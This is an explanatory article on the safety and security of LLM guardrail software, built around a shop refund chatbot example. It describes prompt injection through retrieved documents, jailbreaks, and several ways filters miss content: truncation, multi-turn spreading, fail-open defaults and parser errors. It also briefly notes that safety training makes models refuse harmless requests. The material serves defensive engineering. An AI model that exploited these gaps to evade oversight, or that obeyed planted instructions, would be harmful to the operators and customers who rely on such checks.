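# Safety and security of LLM guardrail and output-filtering software

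## What do guardrail components protect against in a chatbot?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use LLMs to run chatbots that answer customers. Because an LLM can discuss almost anything, it is hard to keep to one job. Users can get a shop's chatbot to produce insults or dangerous advice, and the chatbot can describe a shop policy that doesn't exist. In response, developers add guardrail components, which are software outside the main model that checks or changes the text going into or coming out of it.

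Some guardrail components are a few lines of code that check whether a reply has the right format. Others are language models with billions of parameters (numbers set during training). Developers install most of them as packages or call them as services over the network. They make filtering errors, and like other software, they also have bugs, updates and suppliers.

### One message through a support chatbot

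An imaginary online shop has a support chatbot that answers from a written refund policy. Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery. After that, the shop replaces faulty goods for up to a year. A customer writes that the kettle she received six weeks ago leaks. She includes her name, email address and order number, and asks for a refund.

A customer's message to a shop's chatbot first goes through an input filter, which checks the text before the model receives it. The filter is meant to stop abuse, requests for dangerous information, and jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. It should also stop prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. Injection works because the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's words and any documents as one run of text,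 and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts the model should obey.

NVIDIA calls such checks "rails" in its NeMo Guardrails library. An input rail can either reject a message, which stops all further processing, or alter it. There is no reason to reject the kettle message, but the model doesn't need the customer's email address to answer her. The filter can therefore replace the address with a placeholder, so the company that runs the model never receives it.

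The chatbot then searches the shop's documents for passages about refunds and adds them to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. This opens another route for prompt injection, because if the shop also indexes product reviews or suppliers' manuals, an outsider can plant an instruction in one of them. An input filter that checks only the customer's message will miss it. A retrieval rail discards a suspicious passage, or masks part of it, before the model receives it. NeMo Guardrails also has dialog rails, which keep a conversation on a planned path, and execution rails, which check what passes between the model and outside tools. The shop would need execution rails if its chatbot could issue refunds as well as explain them.

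An output filter checks the model's reply before the customer can read it. Abusive or dangerous text in the reply may mean that a jailbreak got past the input filter. The reply may also leak confidential information, such as a password or another customer's address from an order note. The company Guardrails AI publishes checks on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. One searches replies for patterns typical of API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to paid services. Another compares the reply with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to detect whether the chatbot is repeating them.

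An output filter checks only the text that passes through it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and that reasoning may also need filtering. *TRACE*, a benchmark for guard models (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a question about getting a prohibited item past airport security. The model refused to help in its final reply, but its reasoning had already described how to hide the item. A shop that shows customers the reasoning but filters only the answer would have displayed that description.

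Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a kettle's owner that the shop refunds faulty goods for 60 days, when the policy allows 30. The reply is polite, contains no personal data and breaks no content rule, so the output filter passes it. A grounding check tests whether the documents supplied to the model support the claims in its reply, so it should flag the 60 days. Guardrails AI publishes several versions of this check. One uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, one measures how close the reply and the source are in meaning, and one asks an LLM whether the documents support the reply. All of them compare the reply only with the supplied documents, so if the shop has left last year's policy in its files, a reply that repeats it will pass.

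The last harm arises when the shop's website displays the reply. The page may expect a record in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with fields for the order number and the remedy on offer, and one missing bracket can break the page. More seriously, a reply may contain code that the customer's browser would run. Guardrails AI has a validator, a single installable check, for each problem. These checks cover only the form of a reply, so a valid record can still promise the wrong remedy. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) make a similar point in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* about methods that force a model's output into a fixed grammar, which ensure correct syntax but don't constrain meaning.

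Developers can depart from this order for some checks. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a documentation page for a product described below, lists three times a check can run: before the model call, alongside it or after it. Running a check alongside the call shortens the customer's wait, but the check can then only block the exchange. It cannot mask an email address, because the model already has the message.

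### Four kinds of product

Frameworks call each check at the right moment, collect the results, and block, alter or pass the text accordingly. Guardrails AI's *What is Guardrails?* describes a Python framework in which developers combine validators into input and output guards, and which also helps them get structured data out of a model. The company's PyPI account lists 76 projects, most of them validators, including detectors for personal data, toxic language and jailbreaks, and a test that passes only text of exactly two words. NeMo Guardrails does the same job with configuration files and Colang, its own small language for writing out permitted conversations. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, a team can install it as a library inside its own application or run it as a separate service.

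NeMo Guardrails looks more securely maintained than Guardrails AI, which has had a more disruptive year. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list 0.24.1 as the current version of NeMo Guardrails and show fixes and new features throughout. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* says the company is replacing its private validator registry with PyPI and shutting down the servers that ran some validators' models for users. The guide gives August 6, 2026 as the final date, but *Guardrails AI*, a company profile on the AI Engineer conference site, gives August 25.

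Then, on September 9, Harvey (2026), which makes AI software for legal work, announced that it had bought Guardrails AI. Harvey said the framework had more than 250,000 downloads a month and immediately assigned the team to its own products. In the announcement, Harvey did not name anyone to maintain the open-source library. The last change to the code was on August 26, according to beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), although this is an automated tracker's page and so a weak source. A developer choosing a framework now has reason to consider this one's future uncertain.

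LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, has 15 scanners for input and 20 for output, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Cankurt also reports that the project is archived and that its last release was in May 2025. Ben, writing for the competing vendor Grepture, says it was archived in July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI and development had slowed.

A guard model is a language model or smaller classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Current families include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (apparently the model that Wu and colleagues list as GPTSafeGuard). The 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested range from half a billion to 20 billion parameters. A guard model only returns a label, so another program has to call it and act on the label. Frameworks often do this. In an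 NVIDIA tutorial for a document-based chatbot, for example, NeMo Guardrails calls Llama Guard for moderation and AlignScore for factual consistency.

A guard model stays the same once a developer downloads it. Its maker improves on it by publishing a successor, which the developer must then choose to adopt. The successor is not always better. Llama Guard 4, for example, did worse at judging prompts in the *TRACE* test than the larger version of Llama Guard 3.

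Hosted moderation services offer the same kind of judgement over the network. The developer sends text to a provider, whose classifier sorts it into categories such as self-harm, hate speech or sexual content. Ramnauth and colleagues, who use OpenAI's Moderation API as their example, find such classifiers attractive because they are modular and easy to update, but limited by their fixed lists of categories and finite training data. The shop doesn't have to run a model, but it must send its customers' words to another company and depends on that company keeping the service open, as users of Guardrails AI's hosted servers found out this summer.

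An application can reach its models through a program called a gateway, and some gateways have guardrail features. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM* describes an open-source gateway that puts one interface in front of many model providers and centralizes their keys, spending and routing. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* explains how to add prompt-injection detection and masking of personal data at the gateway. One set of rules then covers every application behind it. NeuralTrust, which sells a filter that plugs into LiteLLM, notes that the gateway does not check traffic that an application sends straight to a provider.

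### The model's own safety training

A chatbot with no guardrail components will still refuse some requests, because the company that made the model trained it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own drafts against a written list of principles, and those criticisms are used in further training. Ramnauth and colleagues stress that the results of both methods are statistical. Training makes bad replies rarer but doesn't rule any out, partly because the examples cover only a small fraction of what people might type. Both methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

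The shop in the example cannot change this training, which could not have included the shop's refund policy. The shop can write instructions in the system prompt telling the model to keep to the policy, but the model may not follow them. A guardrail component can block any text the model writes, and the shop can replace the component in an afternoon without changing the model.

The line between a guardrail and the model's own training is less clear in one common arrangement, the "self-check" offered by NeMo Guardrails. The framework asks an LLM, in a separate prompt, whether the user's message or the chatbot's reply breaks the rules. This counts as a guardrail component because the framework enforces the rules outside the model, but if the developer uses the main model for the check, the check depends on the same training it is supposed to back up. In its tutorial, NVIDIA recommends Llama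 Guard over the self-check for moderation and promises significantly better results. Guard models are also products of training, though, and make errors for some of the same reasons.

### Filter failure and software failure

When it acts as a filter, a guardrail component can create risk by giving a wrong verdict. Many filters score text and flag it if the score reaches a set threshold. An example in Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai* combines a toxicity validator, with a threshold of 0.5, and a validator that forbids mention of competitors, including Apple. The guard passes a proverb about eating an apple a day and rejects a rude sentence about Apple's new phone. Real messages are harder to classify. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unsupported text that a check lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable text that it flags. In the shop example, a miss might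 be the invented 60-day refund, and a false positive might be an angry but legitimate complaint that the chatbot declines to answer.

A guardrail check can crash or time out before it returns a verdict. The component is said to fail open if it then lets the text through, and to fail closed if it blocks it. Which one happens can depend on a default setting that nobody looks at. In LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the instructions for connecting one outside filter, failing open is the default, and the gateway waits 30 seconds before giving up on the filter. With these settings, the shop's chatbot would keep answering without the filter during an outage at the filter's provider.

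Filter failures can do real harm, but the harm is usually confined to the conversation in which it happens, and the model's own training may still limit it. A software failure gives an attacker a way into the machine. The attacker may exploit a bug in the component's code or in a dependency, a package it needs to work (NeMo Guardrails, for instance, needs a C++ library called annoy). The attacker may also use a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software they already trust and install. In the worst case, the attacker can run any program with the rights of the affected process, which is known as arbitrary code execution.

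Those rights tend to be valuable because of the component's position in the chatbot. It has to process text from strangers, which gives outsiders constant chances to trigger a bug. It also receives the full text of every conversation it screens, often before any masking, since a filter that removes email addresses must first receive them. An attacker inside the component could therefore copy what customers write, and could also switch off the checks while the chatbot still appeared to work normally.

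Guardrail software can also expose access keys. LiteLLM's sample configuration reads the keys for the model provider and the outside filter from the environment of the gateway's own process, where an intruder in that process could read them too. A gateway can hold the keys for every provider the company uses. NVIDIA advises developers of tool-using systems to isolate all authentication information from the LLM. This helps against a model that leaks secrets, but it doesn't protect keys held by the guardrail process itself. After an attacker published a poisoned version of Guardrails AI in May 2026, Debian's security-tracker entry *CVE-2026-45758* told anyone who had installed it to remove the package and replace the credentials accessible from the machine, including GitHub tokens and cloud keys.

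A guardrail's classifier can miss content it should catch, and its code can have security vulnerabilities. These two kinds of failure are largely independent, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that a package is safe to install. Both get worse when a package is no longer maintained. An organization that still runs LLM Guard, for example, relies on classifiers that nobody is updating against new jailbreaks and on code whose bugs the maintainers have stopped fixing.

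## How does a filter reach a verdict, and how can the verdict be lost?

When the owner of the leaking kettle writes to the shop's chatbot, the input filter has to decide whether to pass, change or block her message. Some filters look for specific words or patterns of characters. Others score the text with a small classifier, or use a language model to check whether it breaks a written policy. Ordinary code then has to read the decision correctly and act on it in time. If that code fails, a message that the filter correctly marked for blocking can still get through.

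### Word lists and patterns

A filter can use a word list, or blocklist, to flag any text that contains a forbidden term. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes blocklists, including a ready-made profanity list, that developers can apply to users' messages, the model's replies or both.

A regular expression describes a pattern instead of a fixed word. A simple one for email addresses matches some letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a full stop and an ending such as "com". The filter finds exactly where the match begins and ends, so it can mask an address without changing the rest of the message. Patterns work well for anything with a fixed format, such as card numbers, order numbers and API keys.

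These checks cost almost nothing to run, give the same result every time, and let a developer see at once why they flagged something. However, they ignore meaning. A list that contains "kill" flags a customer's question about how to kill limescale, and it passes a threat that uses other words. Developers therefore tend to use these checks as a first stage. In a published example for Conductor, an open-source program for running multi-step workflows, a regular expression screens each message before any model does. The example also uses a smaller model for the later checks than for writing the answer, because guardrails run on every request and would otherwise account for most of the cost.

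### Classifiers that score each category

A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. Training adjusts its parameters so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. To check a new message, the program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each about three quarters of an English word on average. The classifier turns the tokens into numbers, processes them through several layers of calculation, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each category.

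According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of four moderation systems, OpenAI's hosted moderation model returns a score for each category, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. For example, if an angry customer writes that she could strangle whoever packed her kettle, a classifier might give the message 0.35 for violence, 0.20 for harassment and 0.01 for sexual content. The scores don't have to add up to 1, since a message can belong to several categories or to none.

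Other services report a severity level. Microsoft says the filter in its Foundry service combines several classifiers, each with more than two classes. According to Microsoft's *Content Safety Moderation with Windows Copilot Runtime*, the default "medium" setting lets through content with a severity from 0 to 3, and the "low" setting lets through only 0 and 1. A reply that the classifier rates 2 therefore reaches the user under the medium setting but not under the low one.

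*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) compared filters. It gave Llama Guard and OpenAI's general-purpose models a written safety policy, but sent the hosted moderation services of Microsoft and OpenAI only the text to be judged. Such a service has fixed categories, so the shop could not give it a rule of its own, such as a ban on explaining how to repair mains appliances at home.

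### Guard models that read a policy

Most guard models take their rules as part of the input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as an instruction, a policy and the content to judge, joined end to end. The prompt for *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, gives the model the role of safety classifier, describes seven categories of unsafe content, and includes an instruction to give a verdict on one side of a conversation. The model continues this text as it would any other, and the continuation is the verdict. Many guard models write "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes followed by a category. FlexGuard adds a numerical risk score.

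A language model doesn't choose a word directly. It first calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A filter can read the raw scores of the two labels and convert them into a probability. If *a* is the raw score for "unsafe" and *b* the raw score for "safe", then

P(unsafe) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Raising e to each score makes both numbers positive, and dividing by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a guard model gives "unsafe" a raw score of 1.2 and "safe" a raw score of 0.4. Then e^1.2 is 3.32 and e^0.4 is 1.49, so the probability of "unsafe" is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. Only the gap between the two raw scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. Equal scores always give 0.5.

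Google's ShieldGemma uses this method with the labels "Yes" and "No" to answer whether a text breaks a stated policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a version for images, gives a formula with two extra settings. The first, the temperature, divides the scores before the conversion. A temperature of 2 would lower the 0.69 in the example to 0.60. The second adds the same small amount for each label, which also pulls the result towards 0.5. With the temperature at 1 and the added amount at zero, the formula is the same as the one above.

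The filter turns the probability into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba tested its guard model of that name with thresholds of 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for replies. At those thresholds, a filter flags a prompt with a 0.69 probability of being unsafe but passes a reply with the same probability. For the reply to reach the 0.8 threshold, its raw score for "unsafe" would have to exceed its raw score for "safe" by about 1.39, rather than by 0.8 as in the example.

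The right threshold depends on which error does more damage, because lowering it reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. A score of 0.69 can be read as meaning that 69% of messages with that score are unsafe only if someone has compared the model's scores with a large set of labelled messages and found that they match.

Unlike the two-label formula, YuFeng-XGuard's calculation spreads the probability over all its categories. Its built-in policy has 28 categories of risk. The filter takes the most likely category and flags the text only if that category's score reaches its threshold. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to threats, 0.35 to abusive language and 0.25 to "safe". With a threshold of 0.5, the published rule passes the text because the top score is only 0.40, even though the two unsafe categories have a combined probability of 0.75. A developer could avoid this by adding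 up the probabilities of the unsafe categories before applying the threshold.

A written policy also gives an operator only limited control over a guard model. The prompt for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard contains only the names of the built-in categories, and the model learned their meanings in training. An operator can add a category with a full description, or widen or narrow an existing one. When Alibaba added new rules for an online marketplace, YuFeng-XGuard missed 16% of the texts that broke them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 36%. Changing the limits of existing categories was harder, and 35% of the texts that YuFeng-XGuard then flagged were acceptable under the changed rules. Alibaba was testing its own product, but the results suggest that the shop should test any rule it writes before relying on it.

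Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a label. They tend to be more accurate but slow, because they have to generate every word of that reasoning. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard model to perform a fixed number of reasoning steps as internal calculations instead of text. It was about as accurate as a similar model that wrote out its reasoning, and 12.9 times as fast.

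YuFeng-XGuard gives its label first and an explanation only if the developer wants one. In *SentGuard* (2026), a guard model for streamed replies uses the same order so that the surrounding software can act before the explanation is finished. Because a language model writes from left to right, an explanation that follows the label cannot improve the label. The explanation may help a person review the decision later, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached the decision.

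### When code misreads the verdict

A guard model gives its verdict as text, so code called a parser has to extract the label. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* documents the parsers in NeMo Guardrails. One looks for keywords, treating "safe" or "no" as a sign that the content is safe and "unsafe" or "yes" as a sign that it isn't. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", a parser that searched for "safe" first would also pass content labeled "unsafe".

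The meaning of "yes" also depends on the question. A "yes" to whether a message breaks the rules means that the framework should block the message, but a "yes" to whether the documents support a reply means that the reply is fine. NeMo Guardrails handles this by reversing the parser's result for the grounding check. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether the parser returns "true" for safe or unsafe content. A developer who followed the wrong passage would build a filter that blocked harmless messages and passed harmful ones.

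Some verdicts don't have the expected form. In *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*, a forum post, a user of the agent framework CrewAI reports that a guardrail judged a reply valid but wrote extra text after its JSON record. The parser accepted only pure JSON, so it rejected the verdict. A guard model may also answer the user's message instead of classifying it, as two models sometimes did in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The parser therefore needs a rule for text without a recognizable label. One of NVIDIA's parsing functions returns "harmful" in that case, so it fails closed and will sometimes block an acceptable message.

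Reading the raw scores avoids the parser, but the scores must be read at the right token. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of the two labels to measure how often two guard models block harmful prompts. One of the models writes two line breaks before its label, so when the researchers read the scores at the first token, they got a block rate of zero for a model that blocks almost everything.

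The scoring formula hides this kind of error because it ignores every token except the two labels. Suppose the model is about to write a line break, and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.0002 and "safe" a probability of 0.0003. The formula still returns 0.4, which looks like an ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues now add the probabilities of the two labels at the position where they read them. If the sum is not close to 1, they treat the result as a formatting failure.

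Even when the parser reads the verdict correctly, the application still has to act on it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* says that its Guardrails library, which is separate from the company Guardrails AI, raises an exception by default when it finds a violation. An exception is an error that stops the request unless the developer has written code to handle it. The security company Mend offers a library with some of the same setting names but the opposite default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the library returns each check's result without raising an exception. If the shop switched from OpenAI's library to Mend's and kept the default settings, its filter would still detect violations, but nothing would block them unless the shop's own code examined the results.

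Code can also treat a missing verdict as a pass. Portkey, which makes a gateway for language models, publishes sample code for reading the results of its guardrails. If there are no results, the code reports that the text has passed, though a comment in the same code says that an empty list means the guardrails didn't run.

### When the check breaks or takes too long

A guard model may run on a busy server or belong to another company, so some checks will fail or time out. OpenAI's Guardrails library, like LiteLLM's connection to Gray Swan's filter, fails open by default, meaning it lets the text through unchecked. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of a configuration that names a nonexistent model. The check cannot run, so the library reports no violation and the request continues. OpenAI confusingly calls this "fail-safe" mode. A typing mistake could leave a check off for months, and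 customers would be unlikely to complain. Developers can choose a strict mode that raises an exception instead.

Mend has the same default as OpenAI when a check fails to run, but its library marks the failure in the results so that the application can respond. Other products fail closed. According to *Vigil Guard*, LiteLLM's instructions for another outside filter, the gateway returns an error if it cannot reach the filter. LangWatch, which sells monitoring for LLM applications, replaces the chatbot's reply with an error message when its output check is unavailable.

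A single product can fail closed in one situation and open in another. The sample LiteLLM configuration from Fiddler, another monitoring company, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, the gateway blocks the text if it cannot reach Fiddler's service, but passes it if the service responds and one of its detectors times out. A developer who tested the filter only by disconnecting it would see the gateway block the message and could conclude that the filter always fails closed.

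The harm from failing open depends on how often checks fail. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful text when it works, and 2% of its checks time out. If it fails open, it lets through all the harmful text in that 2% and 5% of the harmful text in the other 98%, for a total of 6.9%. That is a modest increase, but during a full outage it lets through all harmful text. If the same filter fails closed, it blocks 2% of ordinary customers on a normal day and all of them during an outage. For a refund chatbot, failing closed seems the better choice, since the shop can show an apology and a phone number.

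TrueFoundry, another gateway company, makes developers choose explicitly among three settings. "Audit" records violations but blocks nothing. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets text through when a check fails, and "Enforce" blocks text in both cases. The company suggests adopting the settings in that order, using "Audit" first to see what the guardrails would catch. This is sensible advice for avoiding disruption, but a team that never reaches "Enforce" will have a filter that fails open.

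### Text that never reaches the filter

Every model has a maximum input length. For many small classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the limit is 512 tokens, or about 380 words. If a message is longer, the code that calls the classifier has to reject it, split it or cut off the excess. Cutting is the dangerous option because part of the message goes unchecked. Suppose a customer pastes in a 900-word email exchange that ends with a threat. A filter that receives only the first 380 words will return "safe", which is correct for those words. The main model usually has a far higher limit, so it then receives the whole message.

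Splitting the text solves this but requires more passes. The 900 words come to about 1,200 tokens, so a classifier with a 512-token limit would need three passes, with enough overlap that each sentence appears whole in at least one. If a guard model also reads a policy, the policy takes up part of the input limit and leaves less room for the text.

A filter may also not see the rest of the conversation. Sai and colleagues define a guard model's task as judging one prompt and one reply, and *SentGuard* instructs the model to judge the current reply and not the user's question. A reply that is harmless by itself can be dangerous in context. Suppose a customer asks whether she can mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. If the chatbot replies "Yes, that works well", a filter that receives only those four words has no reason to flag them. The dangerous part may also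 be several messages back, and some people deliberately spread a request over many messages.

Sending the filter the whole conversation each time gives it the context, but a long conversation eventually reaches the length limit. If the code then cuts the end of the input, the filter may not receive the newest message.

The way an application stores a conversation can undo a correct verdict. Chatbots usually send the model all earlier messages each time the user writes something new. OpenAI warns developers not to add a message to this history until it has passed the guardrails. Otherwise, the application sends a blocked message again with every later turn, and if the filter checks only the newest message, the blocked text reaches the model on the next turn.

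Text from documents and tools can also bypass the filter. NeMo Guardrails has retrieval rails for documents, but developers have to set them up. In OpenAI's library, the ready-made agent (a chatbot that can use tools) checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call. It runs its other checks, including the one for personal data, only on the user's input and the final output. If the shop's order-lookup tool returned another customer's address by mistake, the model would receive it without a personal data check. The output check might still catch the address, but only if the model repeated it in its reply.

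When the model's output is a request to use a tool, LangWatch skips its output check because there is no reply text to evaluate. It advises developers who need to control tool calls to check them separately. For example, a shop whose chatbot can issue refunds would need to add a separate check on those calls.

### Streamed replies

Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still generating it. An output filter must then either delay the text or check it after the user has seen it.

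NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails filters streamed output. The framework collects the model's tokens in chunks of 200. By default, it sends each chunk to the user and then runs the output filter on it. If the chunk fails, the framework ends the stream with an error. The user can therefore see 200 tokens, or about 150 words, before the first verdict. A typical answer about refunds is shorter than that, so the customer would receive the entire reply before the filter had checked any of it.

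NVIDIA gives two alternative configurations, one for speed and one for safety. The safety configuration reverses the order, so the filter checks each chunk before the user receives it. The table shows how each configuration affects a 600-token reply.

| Configuration | New tokens per chunk | Order | Unchecked text the user can see | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | Show, then check | 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 3 |
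| Low latency | 50 | Show, then check | 50 tokens (about 38 words) | 12 |
| Safety first | 300 | Check, then show | None | 2 |

The low-latency configuration exposes less unchecked text than the default because its chunks are smaller, but it runs the filter four times as often. With the safety configuration, the user sees nothing until the model has generated 300 tokens and the filter has checked them. An application could delete text from the screen after the filter flags it, but the user may already have read or copied it.

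Checking in chunks also limits how much text the filter can consider together. By default, NeMo Guardrails repeats the last 50 tokens of each chunk at the start of the next check, so a sentence on the boundary stays whole. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. If a reply is harmful only when a sentence near token 100 is combined with one near token 300, no check will contain both. SentGuard judges a reply sentence by sentence and can return "uncertain" as well as "safe" and "unsafe", which is useful when the meaning depends on text the model hasn't written yet.

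Other products have different defaults. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that guardrails on Amazon's Bedrock service hold back each part of a streamed reply until they have checked it, unless the developer chooses otherwise. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that the company's library doesn't stream by default. If the developer turns streaming on, the output checks run while the user reads, and OpenAI warns that text that breaks the rules may appear briefly. LangWatch's output check can flag a streamed reply but not block it. Developers who change products should check this setting again, because products that offer streaming differ in whether the filter or the user gets the text first.

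### Why a "safe" reply can still be dangerous to insert

A content filter judges what a text means to a reader, but whether the text is safe to put into a web page or a database query depends on how another program interprets its characters. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists unsafe handling of output as a separate risk. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as passing a model's output to other software without enough checking or cleaning. Since users can influence what the model writes, they may gain indirect access to the software that receives its output.

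Browsers treat certain characters in a web page as the start of an instruction rather than text to display. If the shop inserts a reply directly into its page, the browser may run code in the reply, and that code can do whatever the customer can do on the site. This is called cross-site scripting. The code may contain no insult, threat or personal data, so a moderation filter can miss it.

OWASP's remedy is output encoding. Before inserting a reply, the website replaces each special character with a code that the browser displays as that character but does not treat as an instruction. Encoding doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so it doesn't have a miss rate like a filter's. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, which restricts the scripts a page may run, in case the website fails to encode some of the text.

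Databases have the same problem with different characters. Many database queries use an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text. Suppose the shop saves each reply by pasting it into a query, and the chatbot writes to a customer named O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe in her name as the end of the reply and the remaining words as part of the command. This query will probably fail, but an attacker can use the same confusion to change what a query does. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterized queries prevent it by sending the command and the reply to the database separately, so the database never interprets the reply as part of the command.

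How to make a reply safe depends on where it will be used. Encoding it for a web page does not protect a database query, or vice versa. If the same reply goes to a web page, a database and an email, one filter next to the model cannot prepare it for all three, so the code that inserts the reply in each place has to do that.

Parameterized queries are not enough if the model writes the command itself. In an OWASP example, a chatbot turns users' requests into database queries, and a user asks it to delete every table. The resulting query is valid and contains nothing offensive, so a moderation filter could reasonably classify it as safe. OWASP warns that such flaws do more damage when an application gives the model more rights than its users should have. If the shop's chatbot only needs to look up orders, its database account should only have permission to read those orders.

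## How well do grounding checks catch invented answers?

A reply can pass every content filter, display safely on the shop's web page, and still promise the owner of the leaking kettle a refund she can't have. Grounding checks are meant to catch this error by testing whether a reply is grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support every claim in it.

### Groundedness and truth

A grounded reply can be false, for example when it repeats an outdated policy that the shop has left in its files. A reply can also be true but ungrounded. The chatbot might correctly tell the customer that a worn seal can make a kettle leak, even though the refund policy contains nothing about seals. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting such a claim as unsupported. The convention suits refund terms, because only the shop's own documents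 can settle what the terms are. It suits general advice less well, because a strict check will flag some harmless help.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows what a wrong policy answer can cost. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

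Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, rejected this because the chatbot was part of the company's website, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered the company to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The sum is small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers.

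The decision doesn't show whether a grounding check would have helped, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or an employee may have written it into a script years earlier. A check that compared the reply with the bereavement page should have flagged the contradiction, but one that used an old document containing the 90-day rule would have passed the reply.

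### From a reply to a score

A typical grounding check splits the reply into claims, finds the source passages relevant to each one, scores how well those passages support the claim, and combines the scores. *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper about a commercial product for testing chatbots, describes this procedure.

A customer asks a shop's chatbot about a kettle that began to leak six weeks after delivery. The shop's policy has one passage about its 30-day refunds and another about its one-year replacements. The chatbot replies that the customer can get a refund within 60 days of delivery, that the shop also replaces faulty goods, and that it does so for up to a year. A language model usually splits the reply into claims and rewrites each one to make sense by itself, so "it does so" becomes "the shop replaces faulty goods".

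The check then scores each claim against each passage. An entailment classifier gives a score near 1 if the claim follows from the passage. A general language model can also do the scoring. The scores in this table are invented for the example.

| Claim | Refund passage | Replacement passage | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can get a refund within 60 days of delivery | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
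| The shop replaces faulty goods | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The shop replaces faulty goods for up to a year | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

One good source is enough to support a claim, so the check keeps the highest score for each claim. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) describes this rule for checkers that can only read a long document in pieces.

The check still needs one score for the whole reply. The average of 0.08, 0.97 and 0.96 is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the reply passes, and the customer learns that she can have a refund when her 30 days ran out almost two weeks ago. The lowest of the three scores is 0.08, so a check that uses the minimum flags the reply. Averaging gets worse as replies get longer. If the same error appears among ten claims and the other nine each score 0.97, the average rises to 0.88, while the minimum is still 0.08. The whole calculation is

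score of the reply = lowest, over all claims, of (highest, over all passages, of the support score)

The minimum score reaches the threshold only if every claim's score does. Godbole and Jia likewise define a supported reply as one in which the source supports every claim.

Rejecting a reply if any one of its claims fails produces more false alarms, because every extra claim is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested one commercial model that passed 92.7% of the supported claims in a large dataset. If its errors were independent, it would pass a fully correct reply with three claims 80% of the time (0.927 cubed), but one with ten claims only 47% of the time. Errors within one reply probably tend to occur together, so the real loss may be smaller, but a shop that uses this rule has good reason to keep its chatbot's answers short.

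The application can block a flagged reply, show it with a warning, or ask a model to rewrite it. A warning may not protect the company. Air Canada lost a legal case over its chatbot's wrong answer even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

Rewriting helps only with the errors that the check finds. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a detector selected answers for repair. The detector missed 203 answers in which human annotators had marked a hallucination (a statement the model invented), so they were never repaired. About 19% of the answers it did select had no marked hallucination to fix, and rewriting them risked making them worse.

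### Test sets and the checkers before 2025

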